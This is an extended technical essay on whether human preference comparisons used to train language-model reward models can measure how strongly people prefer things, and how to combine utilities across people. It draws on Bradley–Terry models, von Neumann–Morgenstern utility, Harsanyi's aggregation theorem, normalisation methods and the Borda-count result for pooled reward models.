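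Sometimes no amount of comparison data would expose the mistake. People judging the length of lines by eye are sensitive mainly to ratios, so they confuse 100 mm with 102 mm about as often as they confuse 1,000 mm with 1,020 mm. If this held exactly, their choices would meet all three of Debreu's conditions, and the resulting scale would treat the two gaps as equal, even though the second is ten times the first. The scale would correctly measure how easily people tell the lines apart, but not their length. We can detect the difference by measuring the lines with a ruler, but we have no such independent measure of welfare.

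Reward scores can misrepresent how much an improvement matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* points out that if annotators reliably spot both a spelling error and dangerous medical advice, they would choose the better reply nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

Davidson and Marschak saw the same difficulty in 1958. Someone who always prefers 6 cents to 5 cents also always prefers $5,000 to nothing, but it would be absurd to conclude that gaining one cent is equal to gaining $5,000. They quote an old saying from psychophysics that equally often noticed differences are equal "unless noticed always or never", and their theory excludes choices that a person always makes the same way. This avoids the absurd conclusion but also excludes many of the differences that matter most.

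Where suitable trade-offs are available, a defender of choice frequencies can answer this objection by using more than one pair. Suppose Carla also compares correct advice containing a spelling error with perfectly spelled but dangerous advice, and nearly always picks the correct advice. The dangerous advice must then be lower on the scale than the misspelled advice. By adding replies with ten or a hundred errors, we might find one as bad as the dangerous advice. But the hundredth error may matter less than the first, and a dataset containing only minor variations on good answers will not include the necessary comparisons.

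The labels also don't capture trade-offs between different prompts, because annotators normally compare replies to the same prompt. Suppose one model gives a better answer to a medical question, and another gives better answers to two questions where the replies differ only in style. The labels record one win against two, whether the medical improvement is worth 100 and the stylistic ones 0.2 each, or all three are worth the same. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proves that no training method using only such labels can always select the model that the developer would prefer.

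Trade-offs of this kind do occur in training. The researchers followed 100 held-out comparisons during a run of direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average fit improved, but 27% of the comparisons were fitted worse at the end than at the start.

### One label per pair

Thurstone wrote in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* that the law of comparative judgment ideally applies when a single observer judges each pair several hundred times. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* notes that preference datasets for language models typically contain one comparison per pair. The observed win rate for a pair is then either 0% or 100%.

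A hundred repetitions would still not be enough to measure a large gap. If A won all of them, we could be 95% confident that its true win rate was above 97%, which corresponds to a logistic gap of about 3.5, but we could not put an upper limit on the gap.

The finite gaps in a reward model therefore depend on patterns across different pairs. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) says that standard RLHF relies entirely on generalising across pairs to learn how strong preferences are. Suppose Carla sees a concise and a detailed reply to each of 1,000 questions, and picks the concise one 731 times. A network that treats all the pairs as alike will learn a reward gap of 1 in favour of concise replies.

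But Carla may have consistently preferred concise replies to simple questions and detailed replies to hard ones. A network that can distinguish simple questions from hard ones could then fit every label, and its gaps would grow for as long as training continued. The same labels, reflecting the same preferences, would produce a gap of 1 in one network and a much larger gap in another, depending on which distinctions each network can make.

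Using many annotators does not make up for the lack of repeated answers from each one. Thurstone allowed a group of judges' answers to replace one judge's repeated answers, but only as an added assumption, and he warned that it could fail if prejudices divided the group.

### Choices between gambles

A different method, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, works even if Carla's preferences never waver. It uses options whose outcomes depend on chance.

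Suppose Carla has an illness that a doctor could catch today, next month or never. We may set u(today) = 1 and u(never) = 0, since this only chooses a unit and a zero. We then offer Carla a choice between having the illness caught next month for certain and a gamble that gives a probability p of today and 1 − p of never. If p is 1 she will take the gamble, and if p is 0 she will refuse it. Somewhere in between she is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.9, then

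u(next month) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

The month's delay costs Carla 0.1. Going from next month to never costs a further 0.9, which is nine times as much.

Each of Carla's answers is still ordinal, and the magnitudes come from the probabilities the questioner put into the options. If she refuses the gamble at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 but accepts it at 0.9375, she is indifferent somewhere between the last two values. Every further question can halve the remaining range, so seven questions in all narrow it to 1/128.

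The method assumes that Carla can compare any two gambles, that her preferences are transitive, and that small changes in probability don't abruptly change how she ranks gambles. It also assumes independence. If she prefers x to y, she must prefer a coin toss between x and z to a coin toss between y and z, whatever z is. Under these conditions, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that there is a utility function u for which ranking gambles by their average utility matches Carla's ranking, and that only the zero and unit of u are arbitrary.

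Coin tosses are enough for comparing two differences. If Carla prefers a coin toss between w and z to one between y and x, then

½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(y) + ½u(x), so u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z)

This has been difficult to do in the laboratory. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) describes a 1950s experiment by Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel, who needed a chance event that their subjects did not care about in itself. Subjects seemed to prefer heads to tails, and odd numbers on a die to even ones, so the researchers eventually used a die marked with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ. They obtained utility scales for small sums of money, but the results did not settle whether people choose by average utility.

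Ordinary annotation contains no such gambles. An annotator compares two finished texts, and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* formally treats each as a certain outcome. Every reply is a gamble in one sense, because a short reply about headaches leaves Carla with some chance of overlooking an illness. But the annotator does not know that chance, and the developer does not know what the annotator assumes it is, so neither the label nor its frequency yields a utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. A suitable question would be whether the annotator prefers reply B for certain or a gamble with, say, a 90% chance of reply A and a 10% chance of reply C.

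Answers to such questions would suit the last step of training, which maximises the average score of a policy's replies. If the scores were Carla's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, she would prefer a policy with a higher average. Bradley–Terry scores are inferred from how inconsistently she chooses, and the two scales may differ.

### The objection from attitudes to risk

Carla's choices between gambles may depend on how much she dislikes risk, as well as on how good the outcomes are for her. Amartya Sen raised this objection to using von Neumann–Morgenstern utility as a measure of welfare, and John Weymark later developed it. Suppose welfare is 1 if a doctor catches the illness today and 0 if nobody ever does. Every row below describes someone who is indifferent at p = 0.9.

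| How utility depends on welfare w | Welfare if caught next month | Cost of the month's delay | Further cost if never caught | Ratio of the costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = w | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 |
| u = √w | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 4.3 |
| u = the fourth root of w | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1.9 |

In the first row Carla is neutral about risks to her welfare, and in the others she is increasingly cautious. She chooses the same gambles in all three rows, so her choices cannot show which row is true.

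The theorem does not show that Carla's average utility measures her welfare. Baccelli and Mongin point out that average utility is only one way of representing her preferences over gambles. The square or exponential of average utility puts the gambles in the same order when utilities are positive. The function u is therefore cardinal only relative to a representation that takes averages. If utility is the square root of welfare, then adding up people's utilities applies the square-root rule, which favours the worse off, instead of summing their welfare.

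John Harsanyi, whose case for utilitarianism was Sen's target, replied that people's willingness to take risks for an outcome reflects how much that outcome matters to them. On this view, Carla refuses to gamble with her life because she has so much to lose, and we have no reason to posit a distaste for risk separate from her welfare. The reply is plausible when people are thinking only about the outcomes, but less so when they enjoy gambling or find uncertainty distressing in itself. We could count the thrill or anxiety as part of the outcome, but then the same illness would be a different outcome depending on the gamble that led to it, which would make the scale much harder to construct.

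We can also treat the question as empirical. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *'Utilite cardinale' dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for the utility function derived from gambles to match, apart from the choice of zero and unit, a function that measures differences in preference. We could ask Carla directly which of two improvements is larger and check whether her choices between coin tosses agree. If they did, that would be some evidence that her attitude to risk was not distorting the scale.

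The objection does not matter if a developer is choosing a policy for Carla alone and wants only to take the risks she would take, because von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is suited to that whether or not it measures welfare. The objection becomes serious when the developer wants to add her welfare to someone else's.

### Ranking differences directly

We could ask people directly to rank the differences between options. Carla would say whether the step from C to B is larger than the step from B to A. Her answer would still be ordinal, but it would concern two pairs of options instead of two options. If she says the steps are equal, B lies halfway between A and C. Finding further halfway points would divide the scale more finely.

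The answers have to be consistent with each other. For instance, if the step from a to b is at least as large as the step from d to e, and the step from b to c is at least as large as the step from e to f, then the step from a to c must be at least as large as the step from d to f. Baccelli shows that the comparisons of differences that an ordinary ranking already implies satisfy this condition and the other standard structural ones. The extra assumption is that Carla can also compare the many pairs of differences that the ranking leaves uncompared.

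Economists have long disputed whether people can do this. Vilfredo Pareto considered such comparisons in 1909 but thought them too imprecise for science. In 1935 R. G. D. Allen objected that they rest on introspection and that no act of choice could express them. Suppes and Muriel Winet answered in 1955 with an example, which Baccelli and Mongin retell. Someone who owns a toaster and a floor waxer must choose between trading the toaster for a waffle iron and trading the waxer for a blender. The choice shows which trade is the greater improvement, if owning one appliance does not affect the value of another. Measuring losses this way is harder, because someone would have to force the person into one of two bad trades.

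Annotators could supply similar information by ranking pairs of replies by how much better the preferred reply is. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, such a ranking can identify a utility function except for its zero and unit. It can also distinguish cases that choice frequencies cannot. For example, an annotator who would never pick either the misspelled reply or the dangerous one can still say that the danger makes the bigger difference.

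## Finding a common unit between people

Suppose we have an accurate scale for each of three people. Dora prefers reply x to reply y by 3 logistic units, so she picks x 95% of the time. Emil and Faye each prefer y by 1 unit, so each picks y 73% of the time. The assistant has to give all three the same reply.

If a unit is worth the same to everyone, x wins by 3 to 2. But each person's unit is arbitrary, so we could also rescale the numbers to make the gap between each person's best and worst reply 1. If x and y are the only replies, y then wins by 2 to 1. Both calculations are consistent with each person's scale. On the original numbers, x has the larger sum if one of Dora's units is worth more than two thirds of one of Emil's or Faye's, but the three scales don't show whether it is.

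### Doubts about comparing minds

The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons described the difficulty in a passage that opens *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016). He wrote that, for all we know, one mind is a thousand times as susceptible to feeling as another, and that if the ratio were the same for every feeling, "we should never be able to discover the difference".

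Lionel Robbins persuaded most economists in the 1930s to stop relying on such comparisons. He denied that they had a scientific basis but, as a commentary on Mises Wire points out, he did not call them meaningless. In a 1938 article, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), he wrote that his disagreement with economists who accepted them had "very slender" practical implications.

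John Harsanyi thought that doubts about comparing utility between people were exaggerated. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008), he imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. We may get such questions wrong, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful. Yew-Kwang Ng gives a more extreme example in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Most people would agree that your preference for being bitten by an ant over being put in a pool of boiling water is at least a hundred times as strong as Ng's preference for not being bitten by an ant over being bitten.

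These examples make it hard to believe that comparisons between people are always meaningless, but they don't provide a unit for comparing Dora, Emil and Faye, whose stakes are much closer together.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 can look as if it provides the missing unit. It concerns gambles over a set of outcomes. Each person ranks the gambles, and there is also an overall ranking, which we can think of as a planner's. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states three conditions:

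- Each person's ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
- The overall ranking satisfies them too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The planner must then rank gambles by the average value of

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where uᵢ is person i's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility and each weight wᵢ is positive.

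The third condition implies that two gambles that are equally good for everyone are equally good overall, so the planner's value W can depend only on people's utilities. If a coin toss decides between two gambles, each person's utility for the toss is halfway between their utilities for the two gambles, and W is halfway between its values for them. Other odds give averages weighted by those odds. W must therefore be a weighted sum of people's utilities, perhaps with a constant added.

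The theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose the scores of our three people are also their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. A planner with weights of 1, 1 and 1 favours x by 3 to 2, while one with weights of ⅓, 1 and 1 favours y by 2 to 1. Both planners satisfy all three conditions.

We can't even tell which planner treats the three people equally. Dividing Dora's utilities by 3 and multiplying her weight by 3 leaves W unchanged. We could therefore say that the second planner gives Dora a third of the weight she deserves, or that this planner weights everyone equally and Dora's gain is really 1. This ambiguity was one of Amartya Sen's main objections to treating the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018) describes an extra condition that makes the weights unique once we have chosen the utility functions. For each person, there must be a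 pair of gambles where that person prefers one and everyone else is indifferent. But the weights still depend on which utility functions we chose. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi against the objection from attitudes to risk, accepts that the theorem establishes at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

Some other overall rankings do reveal how the planner compares people. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* considers a planner who gives some weight to average utility and some to the utility of the worst-off person. This planner's trade-offs change when one person replaces another as the worst off, which shows where the planner takes their utilities to be equal. The change disappears as the weight on the worst off falls to zero, so a purely utilitarian ranking contains no such evidence. Even when the evidence exists, it shows only how the planner compares Dora with Emil,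 and a developer who is still deciding how to rank replies has no such planner to consult.

### Caring more or answering more consistently

Comparison data have an ambiguity much like the one in Harsanyi's weights. In the Bradley–Terry model, Dora's log-odds of choosing x equal her choice sharpness, β, times her gain from x. Log-odds of 3 therefore fit at least two descriptions of her. In both rows below, Emil and Faye each have a sharpness of 1 and lose 1 from x.

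| Description of Dora | β | Dora's gain from x | Chance that she picks x | Sum of all three people's gains from x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She cares three times as much as the others | 1 | 3 | 95.3% | +1 |
| She answers three times as consistently | 3 | 1 | 95.3% | −1 |

Asking Dora about more replies would not help, because tripling β and dividing all her utilities by 3 leaves her choice probabilities unchanged. In *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (2018), Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa make the equivalent point about a model in which people notice only differences larger than some threshold δ. In that model, multiplying a person's utilities and threshold by the same positive number does not change any of that person's choices.

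People may differ in consistency for reasons that have nothing to do with their welfare. Dora may read carefully at a desk while Emil and Faye answer on their phones. If distraction halves Emil and Faye's β from 1 to 0.5, a model that assumes β = 1 for everyone will estimate their gaps at 0.5 each instead of 1. Option x will then lead by 3 to 1 instead of 3 to 2, although nobody's stake has changed.

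A developer could look for outside evidence, for example by giving all three people a task they have equal reason to get right. If Dora were also three times as precise at judging which of two lines is longer, we would have some reason to attribute her consistency to carefulness. But this assumes that carefulness about lines carries over to judging replies, and that the task matters equally to all three.

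### Just noticeable differences

One response is to use noise as the unit. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed that "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable", as Argenziano and Gilboa quote him. Ng adds that Edgeworth regarded this as a first principle that nobody could prove. In 1952 Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz proposed a related rule that adds up how many discernible levels each person moves up or down.

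Psychologists usually define a just noticeable difference as one that a person detects 75% of the time. On the logistic curve with β = 1, that is a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. Dora's preference is then worth 2.73 noticeable differences, and Emil's and Faye's are worth 0.91 each, so the ratio of Dora's preference to the other two combined is still 3 to 2. Raising the detection rate to 90% would not change the ratio, because on this curve it would double the noticeable difference for everyone. Measuring in noticeable differences is therefore the same as fitting each person's choices with a shared β. A developer who sets β to 1 for all users and averages the resulting rewards has adopted Edgeworth's principle, usually without arguing for it.

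The main axiom in Ng's argument, in the version for an even number of people, is that a change is an improvement if at least half of them noticeably prefer it and nobody noticeably prefers the alternative. The reverse holds for changes for the worse. If half the people gain an amount just too small to notice and the other half lose such an amount, the change is on the boundary between improvements and changes for the worse, so by continuity social welfare must stay the same.

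Take four people and apply two changes of this kind:

| Change | Person A | Person B | Person C | Person D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Total | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Neither change affects social welfare, so their combination doesn't either. Taking two units from D exactly offsets giving two units to A, and the same argument applies to any other pair of people. Social welfare must then be the unweighted sum of utilities measured in these units.

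Argenziano and Gilboa think Ng's axiom assumes too much. It already involves counting people, and it would allow a scheme that takes one cent from someone who won't notice and gives it to someone who will. They replace it with an axiom called Consistency, under which society prefers a change that affects only one person's share of goods exactly when that person does. If the person can't notice the difference, society is indifferent.

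Consistency makes one noticeable step for Emil exactly one noticeable step for society. Any smaller change is too small for both, and any larger one is enough for both. The same is true of Dora, so a step for Dora counts as much as a step for Emil, whatever anyone else has. If changes are whole numbers of steps, social utility is

u₀ = c + Σ (δ₀/δᵢ)uᵢ

where δᵢ is person i's threshold, δ₀ is society's, and c is a constant. Dividing by δᵢ gives more weight to people who notice smaller differences.

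Using noticeable differences as the common unit often agrees with ordinary moral judgements. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest that a disabled driver should get the nearest parking space because that driver notices every extra hundred metres, while other drivers might not. Similarly, a starving person notices what ten cents can buy, but someone who consumes $500 worth of goods a day may not notice another dollar's worth.

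Counting noticeable differences works less well when people differ in discernment. A wine connoisseur detects many differences between an excellent bottle and an ordinary one, so the rule gives the connoisseur the excellent bottle, even if the connoisseur is more discerning only because they could afford to learn about wine. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that tastes develop. Giving a novice some of the good wine now may produce more noticeable differences later, so a sum over time could favour sharing it. This reply doesn't help someone whose insensitivity is permanent.

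Noise is also least informative when we are most confident in our intuitive comparisons. People would make both choices in Ng's example almost every time, and near-certain choices reveal little about the size of a preference.

### Giving everyone the same spread

Another approach ignores noise and equalises some feature of each person's scale. Range normalisation sets everyone's worst option to 0 and best to 1. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens called the resulting sum relative utilitarianism, and in 1999 they derived it from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. The method prevents anyone from gaining influence just by having larger numbers, and it makes y win in our example.

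The result depends on which options we include. Suppose the developer also considers an insulting joke, which Emil and Faye hate. Emil and Faye score the joke at 0, x at 3 and y at 4. Dora scores the joke and y at 0 and x at 3. Their preferences between x and y are the same as before, but the gap between x and y is now a quarter of the range for Emil and Faye and the whole range for Dora. With each range set to 1, Dora gains 1 from x over y, while Emil and Faye together gain 0.5 from y over x. So x wins, although the joke was never a serious candidate.

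Sen also objected that the choice of range is arbitrary, because we could just as fairly set each person's worst option to 0 and make their utilities for all the options add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare several methods of this kind, mainly as ways of weighing rival moral theories, and tentatively favour equalising the variance.

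The choice between equalising ranges and equalising variances matters when one person's preferences are more concentrated than another's. Suppose there are twenty possible replies. Dora likes only x and finds the other nineteen equally bad. Emil and Faye each find ten replies, including y, equally good, and the other ten, including x, equally bad. If everyone's utilities have the same range, y beats x by 2 to 1. To equalise the variances, we divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which is 0.22 of the range for Dora and 0.5 for Emil and Faye. The difference between x and y is then 4.6 for Dora and 2 each for Emil and Faye, so x wins by 4.6 to 4. Dora gets more influence over this choice because her indifference among the other nineteen replies gives her no influence over choices between them.

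Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord aim to give everyone an "equal say". They formalise this idea in two ways and show that reasonable assumptions lead to variance normalisation under both, but to range normalisation under only one. But an equal say is a standard of fair influence, and equal influence need not reflect equal welfare. If Dora really felt everything a thousand times as strongly as Emil, each of these methods would remove the difference.

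We also have to decide which set of options to normalise over. Normalising within each decision can produce cycles. When there are only two options, range normalisation gives every person with a preference a gap of 1 between them, so adding up the gaps is the same as majority voting, and majorities can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore prefer to normalise over all the decisions someone might face, weighted by how likely each is. To do this, a developer would need a probability for every prompt and every set of possible replies, and changing those probabilities could change how much Dora's preferences count.

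Normalisation also gives people a reason to misreport. If Emil wants y to beat x, he can claim that every reply except y is equally terrible, which gives him the largest gap between y and x that range normalisation allows. According to the Alignment Forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no normalisation that leads to Pareto outcomes is immune to lying unless it makes one person a dictator.

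### Money

Money seems to be the outside measure that the other methods lack, because a dollar is the same object whoever holds it. If Dora would pay $3 to get x, and Emil and Faye would each pay $1 to get y, then x has the higher total, at $3 to $2.

But a dollar may not be worth the same amount of welfare to each of them. If Dora is rich, and an extra dollar matters three times as much to Emil and Faye as it does to her, the gains are 3 for x and 6 for y. Adding up the dollars would count Dora's welfare for more because she has more to spend. We could correct for this with weights, but to choose them we would already need to compare welfare between people, which is what we were using money to do.

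### Imagining another person's position

We could also ask someone to judge what it would be like to be each person. Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of turning out to be anyone in the society. The observer imagines being Emil, with Emil's tastes as well as his situation.

Suppose such an observer prefers a coin toss between being Dora with x and being Emil with x to a coin toss between being Dora with y and being Emil with y. If V is the observer's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, then

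V(Dora, x) − V(Dora, y) > V(Emil, y) − V(Emil, x)

so the observer takes Dora's gain from x to be larger than Emil's loss. Preferences like these, over being a particular person in a particular situation, are called extended preferences.

Kenneth Arrow considered a purely ordinal version, called extended sympathy. An observer can judge that Dora with x is better off than Emil with y, but not by how much. This gives level comparability, which is enough for leximin but not for summing welfare.

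Harsanyi points out that comparing levels is enough to find a common unit if we already have a cardinal scale for each person. Add a third outcome, z, in which the assistant gives no reply at all, and suppose that gambles reveal these utilities:

| Person | No reply (z) | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Emil | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Faye | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The gaps between x and y are still 3, 1 and 1. If an observer judges that all three people are equally well off with z and equally well off with y, then 2 of Dora's units equal 2 of Emil's, and x wins by 3 to 2. If the observer instead judges that they are equally well off with z and equally well off with x, then 5 of Dora's units equal 1 of Emil's. Dora's gain from x is then only 0.6 in Emil's units, so y wins by 2 to 0.6. This is like calibrating two thermometers at the freezing and boiling points of water, except that the observer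 has to judge where the matching points are.

Different observers may compare the same people's utilities differently. Harsanyi hoped to avoid this by finding a single function behind everyone's utilities. If R describes everything about a person's psychology that shapes their tastes, then V(A, R) is that person's utility in situation A, and psychological laws would make V the same for everyone. We don't know V, so our estimates would differ, but we would all be estimating the same function.

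Broome rejects a causal argument of this kind because it confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. Emil's upbringing may explain why he prefers y, but it doesn't follow that everyone who knows about it must agree on whether being Emil with y is better than being Dora with x. One observer may value Emil's calm and another Dora's intensity, and Broome sees no reason why their extended preferences should be the same.

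Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, find extended preferences easier to make sense of than many critics do. But they conclude that extended preferences are not a promising basis for comparing people's welfare if we think welfare consists in getting what one prefers. When observers disagree, we would need to combine their extended preferences, which raises a problem like the one in Arrow's theorem.

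Annotators already do something similar when they judge which reply would be better for a user, usually knowing little about that user. Their judgements may be good evidence in cases as clear as the ant and the boiling water, but are much less likely to settle whether one of Dora's units is worth more than two thirds of one of Emil's.

### A shared unit built from preferences

In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) propose a theory of common units that uses only people's ordinal preferences and needs no observer. They look for what the decision theorists Luce and Raiffa called an "outside thing" against which we could measure two people's utilities.

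Start with a case in which money would work. If everyone's utility is the amount of money they have plus some function of everything else, then an extra t dollars raises everyone's utility by t. We can use the same change to measure all of them. Caradonna and Raines observe that the change doesn't have to involve a physical good. A virtual commodity is any family of changes φₜ, for different amounts t, such that

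φ₀(x) = x and φₛ(φₜ(x)) = φₛ₊ₜ(x)

whenever the changes are possible. Adding nothing changes nothing, and adding t units and then s units is the same as adding s + t at once. A virtual commodity could increase everything someone consumes by the same percentage, or it could move probability from a bad outcome to a good one.

A virtual commodity is a unit for the utility function u if

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

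for every outcome x and every possible t. Such a unit exists for some utility function representing a person's preferences if the person always prefers more of the commodity to less, and adding the same amount to two outcomes never reverses the person's ranking of them. Choosing the commodity then fixes the utility function apart from its zero. This is how ordinal preferences can produce a cardinal scale: the sizes come from the amounts of the commodity, just as they come from the probabilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's method.

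Caradonna and Raines call several people's utilities interpersonally comparable if a single virtual commodity is a unit for all of them. By this definition, if two people have identical preferences but one person's utilities are the squares of the other's, no commodity can be a unit for both. A common unit is also impossible if, starting from some outcome, no change would be better for everyone. With x and y as the only outcomes, Dora, Emil and Faye have no common unit, because every change in the probabilities that helps Dora hurts the other two. Adding z makes one possible, since all three want to avoid getting no reply.

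A general test determines whether smooth utilities that meet a mild regularity condition have a common unit. It uses weighted sums of people's utilities, where the weights add up to 1 and some may be negative. If a common unit exists, adding a little of it raises each person's utility by the same amount, so it raises every such sum by that amount too. The utilities therefore have no common unit if, at some outcome, one of these sums has zero slope in every direction. Caradonna and Raines prove the converse, that a common unit exists if there is no such outcome.

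They apply this test to money in an example where three households consume two goods. They measure each household's welfare by how much money it would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is now. At one outcome, weighting the three measures by 6, −9 and 4, which add up to 1, makes the effects of every small change cancel out, so the measures have no common unit even though all are in dollars at the same prices.

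The failure can affect policy. The example compares a tax on the first good with a tax on the second, each raising the same revenue. Adding up the money measures gives a loss of 1.55 for the first tax and 1.31 for the second, which favours taxing the second good. Unlike the money measures, their logarithms have a common unit, a proportional increase in everything a household consumes. Adding up the logarithms gives losses of 0.65 and 0.88, which favours taxing the first good. This second calculation uses a more coherent unit, but it also involves an ethical judgement, because it counts a 1% loss the same for a rich household as for a poor one.

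Caradonna and Raines then ask how a planner should combine utilities that have a common unit. They adapt d'Aspremont and Gevers's 1977 theorem, in which unit comparability and a few other conditions lead to a sum. The original theorem assumes that the rule must work for every possible profile, but here it has to work only for profiles with a common unit, so the old proof does not automatically apply. They show that a planner who uses only the comparisons that the shared unit supports, and who satisfies independence, anonymity and the condition about helping someone without hurting anyone, must still add up the utilities. Their version also gives a reason for unit comparability, which the original theorem assumed.

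### Different units, different sums

People's preferences often permit more than one common unit. A language model gives each possible reply a probability, so we can treat it as a gamble, and virtual commodities can move that probability around. The next table applies four of them to the utilities for z, x and y above. (Strictly, the theory covers gambles that give every outcome some chance, so "x" means x almost for certain.)

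| What one adds more of | Dora's gain from x | Emil's and Faye's gain from y, each | Sum favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability moved from z to y | 1.5 | 0.5 | x |
| Probability moved from z to x | 0.6 | 1 | y |
| Probability moved from z to x and y in the ratio 6 to 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | y |
| The same percentage increase in the probabilities of x and y, taken from z | 0.92 | 0.69 | y |

In the first row, getting y instead of no reply is worth 1 to everyone, so we divide everyone's utilities by 2, which gives the same ratio as the original scores. In the second row, getting x instead of no reply is worth 1 to everyone, so we divide Dora's utilities by 5 and leave the others' unchanged. The ratio in the third row makes everyone's range equal, so the result is relative utilitarianism. In the last row, adding t units multiplies each person's utility by eᵗ, so its logarithm rises by t. Adding the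 logarithms ranks options in the same order as multiplying the utilities, which is the Nash rule. The products are 5 for x and 8 for y.

All four calculations use the same ordinal data. Dora is indifferent between getting y for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of x and a 60% chance of no reply. Emil and Faye are each indifferent between getting x for certain and a gamble with equal chances of y and no reply. Caradonna and Raines show that Harsanyi's weighted sums, relative utilitarianism and the Nash rule all add up utilities in a common unit, and differ only in the unit they use. If the population is sufficiently varied and its preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, the only other possibilities are mixtures of these forms.

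This rules out many ways of combining utilities, such as adding up the cubes of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which would not correspond to any common unit in such a population. The data can also connect people's weights. Emil and Faye have the same preferences, so any common unit must treat them alike. If a fourth person, Gita, had utilities equal to the sum of Dora's and Emil's, a change worth 1 on Dora's original scale and 2 on Emil's would be worth 3 on Gita's. Fixing the unit for Dora and Emil would then fix it for Gita.

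But the restriction can be weak where we most need it. In our example, we can justify any positive weights for Dora and Emil by choosing how to move probability between z, x and y. The same is true for any number of people if each person's utility can vary independently of the others'. A language model has far more possible replies than users, so the preferences of real users may leave most of their relative weights open. To find out, we would also need annotators to answer questions about gambles, which they don't normally do.

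Caradonna and Raines say their theory shows when treating utilities as having a common unit is justifiable, and that it doesn't claim to measure what people feel. Where several units are admissible, they say, choosing among them requires further economic or ethical considerations. The equation u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t makes the added commodity worth the same to everyone by definition. If Dora felt everything a thousand times as strongly as Emil, neither her preferences nor the list of admissible units would change.

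Ordinal preferences over gambles can therefore give each person a scale, show that some proposed sums have no coherent unit, and show what we must assume to use each remaining unit. In the first row of the table, we assume that replacing no reply with y does as much good for Dora as for Emil. In the second, we assume that replacing no reply with x does as much good for Dora as for Emil. A developer can look for evidence about either assumption, for instance by finding out what each person needs the reply for, and doesn't need an exact exchange rate between their scales. The sum for x is larger if replacing no reply with y does more than two thirds as much good for Dora as for each of the others.

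## What a single reward model fitted to many people maximises

Most developers pool everyone's comparisons, discard the record of who made each one, and fit one score to each response. They don't choose a common unit, but the fitted scores still combine people's preferences in a way we can derive.

### The Borda theorem

Take a single prompt, and suppose we have unlimited data. We then know P(y, z), the share of comparisons between responses y and z that y wins across the whole population. Let D(y) be the probability that the developer samples y for a comparison, and let F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) be the logistic curve. If β is 1 and every response can have its own score, training minimises

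loss = −Σ D(y) D(z) P(y, z) log F(r(y) − r(z))

The sum covers each pair twice, once for the comparisons that y wins and once for those that z wins. If we vary r(y) and hold the other scores fixed, the slope of the loss is

D(y) × Σ D(z) [F(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)]

where the sum now runs over z only. At the minimum this slope is zero for every response, so

Σ D(z) F(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ D(z) P(y, z)

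The right-hand side is the Borda score of y, the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers y to a randomly drawn alternative, with a response drawn against itself counted as a tie. The left-hand side is the fitted model's prediction of this probability. Because F is increasing, the left-hand side is larger for responses with larger r(y). The reward model therefore ranks responses in the order of their Borda scores.

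Halpern and colleagues trace this result to Ernst Zermelo, who gave the last equation in 1929. Bradley and Terry, Ford, Daniels and Jech later rediscovered or restated it, all assuming that choices really follow a Bradley–Terry model. Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in close to its present form, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved it for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), adding a small penalty on large scores that guarantees a best fit exists. Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation produces the same order.

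We can also split the Borda score by person, with each person contributing the probability that they would pick y over a random alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that if someone's choices never waver, this probability is the share of alternatives they rank below y. Pooled training therefore puts everyone on a common scale from 0 to 1, but a response that someone finds vastly better than all the others scores no higher for that person than it would if they found it only slightly better.

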